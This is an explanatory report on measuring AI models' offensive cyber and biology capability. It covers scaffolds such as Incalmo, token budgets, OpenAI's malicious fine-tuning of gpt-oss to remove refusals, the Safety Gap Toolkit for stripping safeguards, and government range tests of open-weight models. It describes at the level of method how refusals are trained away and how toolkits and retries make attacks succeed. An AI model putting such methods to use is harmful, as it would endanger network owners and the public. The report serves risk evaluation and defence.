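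The gap is smaller on stricter measures. Incalmo succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks and captured every important asset on only 9. But the command-line agent did neither on any network and never captured more than 24% of the assets.

Singer and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, using ten of the networks and ten models. When the models had to choose from 19 detailed actions instead of the five broad tasks, none succeeded on any network. Without access to the records and route-finding, each model succeeded on one to five fewer networks. The choice of model mattered less. With the full system, all ten models succeeded on at least six networks, and small models with the toolkit did better than large ones without it. In the Equifax simulation, Claude Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo copied all the target databases, while the larger Sonnet 4 with a command line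 got a single file.

If the planner matters so little, most of the attacks' success may come from the toolkit. Caldera, a conventional attack-simulation program with more than 1,000 built-in actions and no language model, mostly failed on the same ten networks, which suggests that automation without good planning isn't enough either. But Caldera is a different toolkit from Incalmo, so a fairer control would be a simple program that always took the next route Incalmo's route-finder recommended. If that program did nearly as well as Claude, little of the danger would come from the model.

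Other features of the test made success easier than it would be in practice. The networks had no defenders, and every flaw in them was already publicly known. The same team designed the networks and the toolkit. Anthropic acknowledged in its summary of an earlier version that the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind. Attacking real networks would require new tools.

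In 2025, Singer and colleagues got meaningful results only from closed models, while Llama 3 and DeepSeek models failed to follow the instructions. The best open-weight models would probably succeed now, because they are far ahead of Haiku 3.5, a small model that was good enough. The code is also public, so an attacker would not have to develop it.

Stronger models also need such toolkits less. Anthropic later found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete the Equifax simulation with only standard security software. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, took this as a sign that automated attacks would greatly change cybersecurity. But Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five trials, on a flaw that has been famous since 2017, and it made no meaningful progress on five of nine networks without the toolkit. Still, at least on the Equifax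 network, testing with the toolkit had shown in advance what a later model could do with ordinary tools.

### Does the choice of scaffold always matter this much?

Incalmo supplied knowledge that the models lacked. General-purpose scaffolds supply much less, and the evidence on how much they change scores is mixed and comes mostly from programming tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases in which the same model scored very differently under different scaffolds. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests the repair of real software, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own. The score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, varied by up to 15 points on a related test.

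A larger comparison, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), found much smaller effects. It ran three open-weight models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) on 642 tasks under three scaffolds. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. These percentages make the differences look smaller than they are. If about half of all runs succeed, 0.3% of the variation corresponds to success rates that typically differ by two or three percentage points between scaffolds, and Inkling's success rate was 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one scaffold than with the other two. The scaffold had a bigger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another, so an attacker with a fixed token budget could solve twice as many tasks by choosing the more efficient scaffold.

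All three scaffolds let the model run commands and edit files, and capable models may need little more than that for programming. A scaffold seems to matter most when it makes up for something the model can't do, as Incalmo did. Evaluators can't know in advance whether a scaffold will do this, so they have good reason to try at least one specialised toolkit alongside a general scaffold.

Attackers could also use several scaffolds. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) ran different hacking scaffolds with the same model on the same challenges and argues that combining them works best, since scaffolds of different designs can succeed on different challenges. Some of that benefit would come from the extra attempts alone. To isolate the benefit of combining scaffolds, an evaluator would have to give the best single scaffold as many attempts as the combination gets in total.

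### Longer runs and larger token budgets

In Wei and colleagues' experiment, a single attempt stopped improving after about 40 steps, often because the agent was stuck repeating a command. Newer models can make use of far longer runs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested several, using software that summarised earlier work whenever a model's memory filled up. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Runs with the higher limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

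Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points but required twice as many extra tokens as the one before. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this effect by how long tasks take a skilled person. With 2.5 million tokens, the leading models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take about 2 hours, and with 50 million, tasks that take about 14 hours. Long tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest ones first. On one of AISI's cyber ranges, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

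*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) tested ten closed models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. All ten were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit. Newer models solved harder tasks, and did so more consistently, so a low limit understates their abilities more than those of older models.

The team also tested whether a fixed number of tokens works better in one long run or ten short ones, using five sets of tasks outside cybersecurity. On command-line tasks, the closest to hacking, splitting the budget raised average success from 66% to 72%, but only when the total was at least 5 million tokens. Newer models gained less, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found a similar trade-off in tests from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Agents kept improving across that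 range, but each additional token helped less, and past a certain point spending the budget on fresh attempts worked better than extending a run. Four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 followed the same pattern.

This matters for targets that an attacker cannot reset. If new models gain more from one long attempt and less from many short ones, locking accounts after a few failures will offer less protection than the Princeton experiment suggests. This is an extrapolation, because the tests had no defenders watching for intruders, and a long attempt gives defenders more to notice.

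More spending doesn't help with every security task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with the budget, though the gains varied widely between models. Extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive test in which agents investigated security records. These results show that an evaluator can't assume a budget suited to one kind of task will suit another, but two tests aren't enough to establish that cheap computing favours attackers.

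### Testing until scores level off

Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep increasing the number of attempts and steps until scores stop improving, and publish evidence that scores have levelled off. Without that evidence, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a test that ended too early. Wei and colleagues reviewed seven earlier evaluations. Five repeated their attempts, but most used a fixed number, and only two varied the number of steps.

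The evidence is a curve of success against budget. McFadyen and colleagues judge whether it has levelled off by looking at the last doubling of the budget. If S(T) is the score in percentage points at the limit of T tokens, the rate of improvement per tenfold increase is

g = (S(T) − S(T/2)) / log₁₀ 2

A curve counts as nearly flat when g is below 1. An agent that scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 62% with 50 million has g = 2 / 0.301, or about 6.6, so the test should continue. The threshold is strict because it allows the last doubling of tokens to add only 0.3 percentage points. With 71 tasks and five runs of each, two late successes are enough to exceed that. Chance can easily produce or prevent two late successes, so it is worth repeating the runs before calling a curve flat.

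A flat curve may also result from a fault in the scaffold. An agent that repeats the same command will not benefit from more steps, and one that has run out of memory can't use them. The researchers in the Princeton experiment saw both problems, which may partly explain why the curve levelled off at 40 steps. Reading the failed runs often reveals the cause. Trying a second scaffold is a stronger check, because a real limit of the model should show up under both.

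Some curves will still be rising when the money runs out. AISI describes one way to choose a stopping point, based on the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high at very small budgets, where almost every attempt fails, then falls, and rises again once most of the extra money goes into runs that have already gone wrong. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, for example, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one.

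A criminal who wants many victims cheaply could sensibly choose the budget at the lowest point on that cost curve. That budget is too low for a government that wants one particular target and will pay whatever a single success costs. If scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, an evaluator can report only a lower bound on the risk from such a government, together with the curve, the token and step limits, and the scaffold used.

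## How do developers estimate the worst that a modified model could do?

Nobody can recall open weights, so a developer has to estimate before release how dangerous others could make the model. One way is malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer's staff train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, or to get better at something dangerous, and then test the result.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI estimated the worst that a modified version could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and the results, which contributed to the company's decision to publish the weights.

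### An attacker with a seven-figure budget

OpenAI assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, has good training software, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's own best training methods on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two released models.

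The researchers relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. One run rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on a test of difficult science questions stayed about the same. Further runs trained the model for biology and hacking. The researchers also tested the version trained only to comply, so they could tell how much of any gain came from new skill and how much from willingness to answer.

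OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, defines a level called High. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged that o3, its closed reasoning model, fell below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so the researchers used o3 as a reference point for gpt-oss's scores. If gpt-oss still scored below o3 after they had made it as dangerous as they could, it was presumably below High too. They also compared it with three rival open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see whether releasing it would add to what anyone could already do with models available for download.

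The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals. This approximated what an attacker might get from the real o3 through jailbreaks or by splitting a task into harmless requests, as Jones and colleagues had done with Claude.

### Biology scores rose

In the biology run, the researchers taught the model to search the web while it worked and trained it on a mix of public and internal biology questions. They then gave it four main tests. Gryphon Free Response requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The other three have mostly harmless content. One covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that seldom appears in print. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench, the last test, from 52 unpublished protocols that scientists with doctorates had used in their own laboratories, so no model could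 look up the answers.

Scores rose most on Gryphon Free Response, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the trained model passed the expert baseline of about 20%. On ProtocolQA, the trained model stayed below the experts' 54%, even though the researchers had written extra training data for that skill. Having several copies of the model vote on an answer brought no further improvement.

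The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. It usually matched or slightly outperformed the rival open-weight models, and clearly outperformed them only on TroubleshootingBench. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On these, the model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available.

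Filtering hazardous material out of training data is supposed to be a safeguard that survives tampering. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. If that had worked, gpt-oss should have been worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut, but it was not. Casper and colleagues note that filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks in other experiments, and they suspect that success depends on how a developer does the filtering. Halving some datasets is also a much milder step than removing a subject entirely.

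### Hacking scores barely moved

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They gave it a command line and web access but blocked sites that contained solutions. They kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. Training seemed to raise the score on these slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. They also tested the models on five cyber ranges, four easy and one medium. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints.

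In biology, much of the gain had come from removing refusals and adding web search, but neither helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused a hacking task in the tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model did not try to search in 74% of runs, and searching turned up something useful in only 4%. The model mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early. It had already been trained extensively to carry out long tasks before the experiment. Training it on another model's successful runs, or having it propose several actions at each step and pick the best, never added more than four percentage points.

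An attacker could also just keep trying. To estimate how far that would go, the researchers fitted a curve to the scores they had and extended it:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt and k is the number of attempts. The exponent α is 1 if the attempts are independent and smaller if the model tends to repeat its mistakes. If p is 10%, reaching a 75% chance of success takes 14 attempts with α = 1 and 174 with α = 0.5. For gpt-oss on the professional challenges, the fitted curve gave 367 attempts.

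That figure is rough. The formula assumes that enough attempts will eventually solve every challenge, so if the model can't solve some challenges at all, 367 is too low. It could also be too high, because an attacker can change the prompt after each failure, the method that worked best in the Princeton experiment. Wallace and colleagues think hundreds of attempts may be feasible for a well-funded group searching downloaded code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

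### Which way the errors run

The study used simple scaffolds that gave the model a browser or a command line and little else. The researchers say that specialised hacking software and teams of models, among other things, might have raised its scores. An expert-built toolkit made an enormous difference in the experiments by Singer and colleagues, so gpt-oss's failure on five ranges with a bare command line is weak evidence about what it could have done with such a toolkit. The training data was also limited. For instance, it contained plenty of codebreaking puzzles but no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. Both shortcomings would make gpt-oss look less dangerous than it was.

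The comparison with open-weight rivals probably overstates how much capability gpt-oss added. The researchers had no capacity to train DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models in the same way, so they compared a gpt-oss tuned for the worst case with rivals roughly as their developers had released them. An attacker could have tuned the rivals too. A smaller difference would support OpenAI's claim that the release added little, but it wouldn't show how dangerous the whole group of models had become.

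It is harder to say whether the tests overstate or understate the risk. Most are harmless proxy tasks about steps where attackers are likely to get stuck. A model can do well on written questions about laboratory work without helping anyone carry it out, and only laboratory trials with novices can check whether it helps. It can also help in ways that no question covers. Some margins of error were several percentage points wide.

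The study's scores are now mainly of historical interest, though its procedure has held up better. OpenAI's point of comparison, o3, dates from April 2025, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by only four months on average. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update. An attacker today would start from a much stronger model than the one OpenAI tried to make dangerous.

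### What outside reviewers changed

OpenAI had METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review the method while it could still be changed. METR read an early draft with preliminary results for o4-mini, descriptions of the training data, and records of test runs. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions for better elicitation and additional tests that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent.

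Several of METR's urgent requests to OpenAI concerned ProtocolQA, one of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time. o3 had already passed the expert baseline on the other three. A model that passed it on ProtocolQA as well might have counted as High, so an error in this one test could have changed the outcome. An early version of the test did overestimate how well models performed, and OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. Also at METR's urging, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on tasks that resembled ProtocolQA, using protocols into which o3 had inserted mistakes. In response to other urgent requests, OpenAI specified the assumed attacker's resources, reported results for the version whose only change was that it no longer refused requests, and showed how scores changed with more computing at test time, though only partly for biology.

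OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table shows that it adopted eight, including five of the six urgent ones but only two of the six proposals for additional tests. METR considers the sixth urgent recommendation, which asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process" and later added that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check that the modified gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they cannot check how far either model was from High.

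The review had other limits. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to the contents of an earlier draft. METR was also not asked whether the weights should be released, or what would happen if someone with more money improved them. It gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate purposes and publishes the result, which an attacker could then build on without paying for the start-up's work.

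### Separating knowledge from willingness

Few developers can spend a million dollars imitating an attacker. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, offers a cheaper measurement. Its free software removes a model's safeguards and compares how dangerous the model is before and after.

Ideally, they would ask the model realistic dangerous questions and have experts mark the answers. They know of no such test, and publishing one could itself help attackers. So they measure two things separately. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The software reads off which option the model considers most probable, so it gets an answer even from a model that would have refused. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests, from a set of about 1,100 on biology, chemistry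 and hacking, that the model goes along with. Multiplying the two gives what Dombrowski and colleagues call effective dangerous capability:

E = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is E after the safeguards are removed minus E before. A hypothetical model that answers 70% of the test correctly and complies with 10% of dangerous requests has an E of 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07. Removing its safeguards damages its knowledge slightly, so accuracy drops to 68%, but compliance rises to 95%. E is now 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646, which makes the model more than nine times as dangerous by this measure and gives a safety gap of about 0.58.

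Multiplying assumes that the model is equally likely to comply whether or not it knows the answer. The assumption matters little in this example, because the gap would lie between 0.53 and 0.68 however much knowledge and compliance overlapped. Guessing is a bigger problem. A model that knows nothing but always complies gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, so its E is about 0.25 and it appears more dangerous than the invented model with its safeguards on.

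A small gap between the results before and after safeguards are removed may mean that the model knows nothing dangerous, or that it had no safeguards to remove. Only the result after removal matters to an attacker. The gap is useful mainly to people who have relied on tests of the released version, because it measures how much those tests missed.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The gap between what a model would do with its refusals intact and what it could do without them widened with size, because larger models contain more knowledge for refusals to withhold. These models are now old, but a newer pilot study on terrorist misuse, described in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, also found almost no guardrails left on open-weight models whose refusals had been removed.

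The measure covers only the removal of safeguards, so it does not capture the worst case. Training a model in a dangerous subject, as in the gpt-oss study, could also raise its accuracy.

### More dangerous than what?

OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss rested largely on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what attackers can already do without it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) takes the concept from a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. The case for judging releases this way is that if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, withholding another model prevents little harm and deprives everyone else of its use.

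Wallace and colleagues say they gave this comparison more weight than in OpenAI's earlier releases because the company could do so little once the weights were out. But the irreversibility of a release could equally be a reason to give more weight to how dangerous the model is in itself, since the existing models may turn out to be more dangerous than anyone thought.

Marginal risk also depends on the baseline evaluators choose. The modified gpt-oss added some risk compared with an unmodified DeepSeek R1, but almost none compared with o3 without its refusals. Zhang complains that developers who assume different attackers are in effect using different baselines, even when they appear to be discussing the same risk.

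Risk can also build up over several releases, even if each adds only a little. Suppose the best freely available model gives a certain kind of attacker a 10% chance of success, and society's defences could cope with anything up to 30%. Developers agree to publish a model only if it raises the attacker's chance by no more than three percentage points over the best model already available. The next seven releases raise it to 13%, 16%, 19%, 22%, 25%, 28% and 31%. Each release complies with the rule, but the seventh exceeds the 30% that society's defences could cope with. With a new model every two months, reaching that point would take 14 months.

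Ordinary testing might not detect each small improvement. On a set of 100 tasks, a score of around 20% has a standard error of four points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of nearly six, so a three-point improvement would be hard to distinguish from chance. To detect it reliably, evaluators would need well over a thousand tasks, or a design that compares the models task by task. Each developer could therefore truthfully report that its model was not significantly more capable than the previous one.

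Measuring from a fixed date would reveal the trend. If the developers had allowed a total rise of ten percentage points above the original 10%, the fourth release would have failed. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about such a series and want developers to consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing whether the accumulated rise should change the threshold for release.

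Looking only at absolute risk also has a drawback. If a developer holds back the seventh model and a competitor publishes an equivalent a month later, the developer has given up the benefits of release and kept the attacker's chance at 28% for only one more month. That month may be useful for preparing defences, though, and governments can use a known danger line to decide when to act, even if no single company is to blame for reaching it. In the framework by Tse and colleagues, the line depends partly on how well a society can withstand attacks, so better screening of DNA orders or faster software repairs would raise it.

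The two approaches can lead to contradictory recommendations for the same model. Tse and colleagues propose lighter testing for open-weight models well below the closed frontier. Suppose the frontier has reached 60% in the example above and a new open-weight model reaches 40%. The new model would qualify for lighter testing because it is far behind the frontier, even though it is ten points over the danger line. It may also be more dangerous than the 60% model, whose developers can monitor users and suspend their accounts. A rule based on distance from the frontier works only while the frontier is below the danger line.

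### How many developers do this?

Judging by their publications, few developers estimate the worst that a modified model could do. Dombrowski and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta reported that it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but not how it did so or what it found. Alibaba published a short safety test of Qwen2.5 as released, and DeepSeek published no safety tests of R1. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* late that year, Casper described a big gap between the evidence that tampering works and the number of developers who test for it.

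In the broadest count, Paskov and colleagues at RAND, the American policy research organisation, found that only one of 37 model families met all four of their criteria, which they call proportional evaluation. They argue that existing tests, designed mostly for closed models, omit risks peculiar to open weights. Reviews like this depend on what developers disclose, and some developers may test more than they publish. But outsiders cannot rely on undisclosed tests, and a company with reassuring results would have good reason to publish them.

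*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that testing under malicious fine-tuning is uncommon and that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. The second problem may partly explain the first. Developers have no agreed procedure to follow, and the only detailed example comes from a company with far more computing power than most.

Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the developer of GLM-5.3, report that vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings. The company then provided access through an API, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Releasing a model in stages gives testers more time, but whether they find the worst case depends on how aggressively they are allowed to test it.

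### Whose budget to assume

How much effort developers should put into modifying a model for these tests depends on the attacker they assume, and most are vague about this. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve companies. Magic, a small developer, was unusually specific about hacking, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. Others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and four described no attackers at all. Leading open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published no such descriptions.

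Zhang proposes that evaluators fill in a profile before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's design in advance. The profile has six entries, each with four or five levels: skill with AI, knowledge of the dangerous subject, size and structure of the group, equipment and facilities, money, and time. The levels for money are under $1,000, up to $50,000, up to $1 million, up to $10 million, and over $10 million.

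Zhang set these boundaries using the costs of real attacks. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in today's money, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. Malicious fine-tuning on the scale of the gpt-oss study falls in the range from $1 million to $10 million, while the experiment by Wei and colleagues, which cost under $36, is at the very bottom. These budgets differ by a factor of more than 27,000, so a single test score cannot show what both attackers could do.

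One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiologist who works alone, with access to a university laboratory, several months and less than $1,000. This person already knows the science, so evaluators would learn little from factual questions and more from testing whether the model helps trained biologists plan a long project. The other example is a criminal gang of five with up to $1 million, rented servers and a few days. They can build scaffolds and connect tools, but they lack the skill to retrain a model and know little about any particular target. Here an evaluator would give the model good tools and several work sessions, and measure how much faster it gathers information about a victim. Profiles like these also help evaluators decide details such as whether to allow five attempts or a hundred.

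The profiles are a proposal from a master's project, and nobody has shown that tests based on them predict misuse any better. Data on expensive attacks is scarce, as Zhang admits. Spending on past plots may also be a poor guide to what an attacker can do with AI, because the same money buys more capability as computing and models get cheaper.

Profiles can also mislead if evaluators assume that each attacker relies only on its own resources. The microbiologist and the gang could download a model modified in a million-dollar training run that neither could carry out. For an open-weight model, evaluators should therefore assume the weight-modification budget of the richest group likely to share its work, but still limit equipment, time and number of attempts to what the attacker could manage.

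## What have cyberattack tests of recent open-weight models found?

In 2025, OpenAI tested its modified gpt-oss and other models on five cyber ranges, and none of them completed a range without hints. A year later, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

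Evaluators published several such tests in the summer and autumn of 2026. Most used the models as released, with a simple scaffold, so the results are lower bounds on the capability of systems an attacker could build.

### AISI's comparison of open and closed models

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, was the institute's first public estimate of the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and frontier models. AISI chose the two open-weight models that looked likely to be best at hacking at the time, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a June release from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

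One part of the comparison used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security knowledge, eight normally need an expert with more than ten years' experience, and the other 44 fall in between. Each model had five attempts at every task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens.

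At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Each open model still matched the same closed models when AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens. This suggests that a low token limit did not distort the first comparison, even though newer models tend to gain more from higher limits.

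The other part used cyber ranges. The main one, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, then stalled around step 11. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for hacking even when it was new. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges.

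The open models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs would help if DeepSeek's failures were partly due to chance, but not if it always got stuck on a step it couldn't do.

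AISI's ranges leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in. Nobody is watching for intruders, there is no defensive software, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. But AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, and it thinks this led it to underestimate them slightly. The Incalmo results suggest that an attacker with a specialised toolkit might gain much more.

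### From single steps to a whole attack

GLM-5.2 was further behind on the range than on the narrow tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) describes a sharper contrast, in which the model solved three difficult isolated tasks but completed none of the multi-stage scenarios. On the isolated tasks, it changed its approach when the first one failed. In the scenarios, it often surveyed the target or carried out an early stage of the break-in but failed to build on it. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had comparable technical skill on isolated tasks and did better on the full scenarios.

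A simple calculation helps explain how this can happen. If an attack has n steps, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before, the whole attack succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 32-step attack about 19% of the time. Raising the per-step rate to 99% increases that to about 72%, making a complete attack almost four times as likely. In a test of single steps, the same improvement looks small, and an evaluator would need nearly 300 trials of each model to detect it reliably.

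The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, which they seldom are. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time on 31 steps and 10% of the time on the remaining one. Its average is 96%, so the formula would predict that 29% of attacks succeed, when only 7% would. GLM-5.2 may have stalled at step 11 because of one such hard step, although AISI could not tell whether stalled models lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long task.

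It also assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. But an agent that misunderstands the network early on may carry the mistake into every later step, while one that finds an administrator's password may find the remaining steps easy. If an agent gets every step right in half of its runs and 90% of steps right in the other half, its average is still 95%, but it completes 52% of its attacks instead of the 19% expected if steps were independent.

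Retries matter even more. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its attempts at each step would complete fewer than one attack in a thousand with one try per step, but 77% of attacks with three independent tries per step. On a range without defenders, the only downside of the extra tries is that they use more tokens.

Ten runs are too few to estimate Kimi K3's success rate precisely. It completed all 32 steps once and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The other nine runs must therefore have averaged about 15 steps. If all steps were equally hard and independent, a model that averaged 17 steps would complete about a quarter of its runs. One success in ten is consistent with that rate, but also with any true rate from under 1% to about 45%. The best closed model in earlier tests had completed the network in seven of ten attempts.

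Weakness in one skill doesn't rule out a complete attack either. UK AISI / CAISI also tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test based on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns points for each stage it reaches towards a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw), and the last stage is running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the leading American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 still completed the network attack once, so that attack evidently didn't depend on the skill it lacked.

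### How CAISI and SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models

CAISI had already tested GLM-5.2 on its own. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. That is a lag of four months, the same as AISI found on narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the points on ExploitBench and solved 39% of a set of difficult capture-the-flag tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April but released only to selected organisations, scored 57% and 66%.

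To put models that have taken different tests on one scale, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school testing. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, a model scoring 400 points higher has a 91% chance.

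This makes results easy to compare, but it assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, so tasks that are hard for one model are hard for all of them. Irregular's results fit that assumption poorly, because models with similar skill on isolated tasks performed differently on long ones. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, found another exception, which a ranking of single models does not capture. On ten break-in scenarios, DeepSeek v4 Pro was weaker overall than GLM 5.1 but approached the scenarios differently, so the two together were more capable than GLM alone.

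CAISI tried to measure skill separately from willingness. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers. For the closed models, it tested skill on versions with the outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off. It left every model's refusal training in place, including GLM-5.2's. This probably made little difference for exploit development, because GLM-5.2 never refused in ten exploit-building tasks that did not state a malicious purpose. It did refuse most of 30 requests that stated one.

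Evaluators without such arrangements have a harder time comparing open and closed models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI also found GLM-5.2 a few months behind the leading closed models. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that it could not finish the cybersecurity benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused nothing. Counting those refusals as failures would have understated the closed model's skill and the open model's lag.

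### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It also initially limited the most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users (KrASIA, *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*).

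Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require before organisations can use their most capable models for exploits. Two weeks is long enough for partners to test a model, but it gives software makers little time to fix the flaws the partners find.

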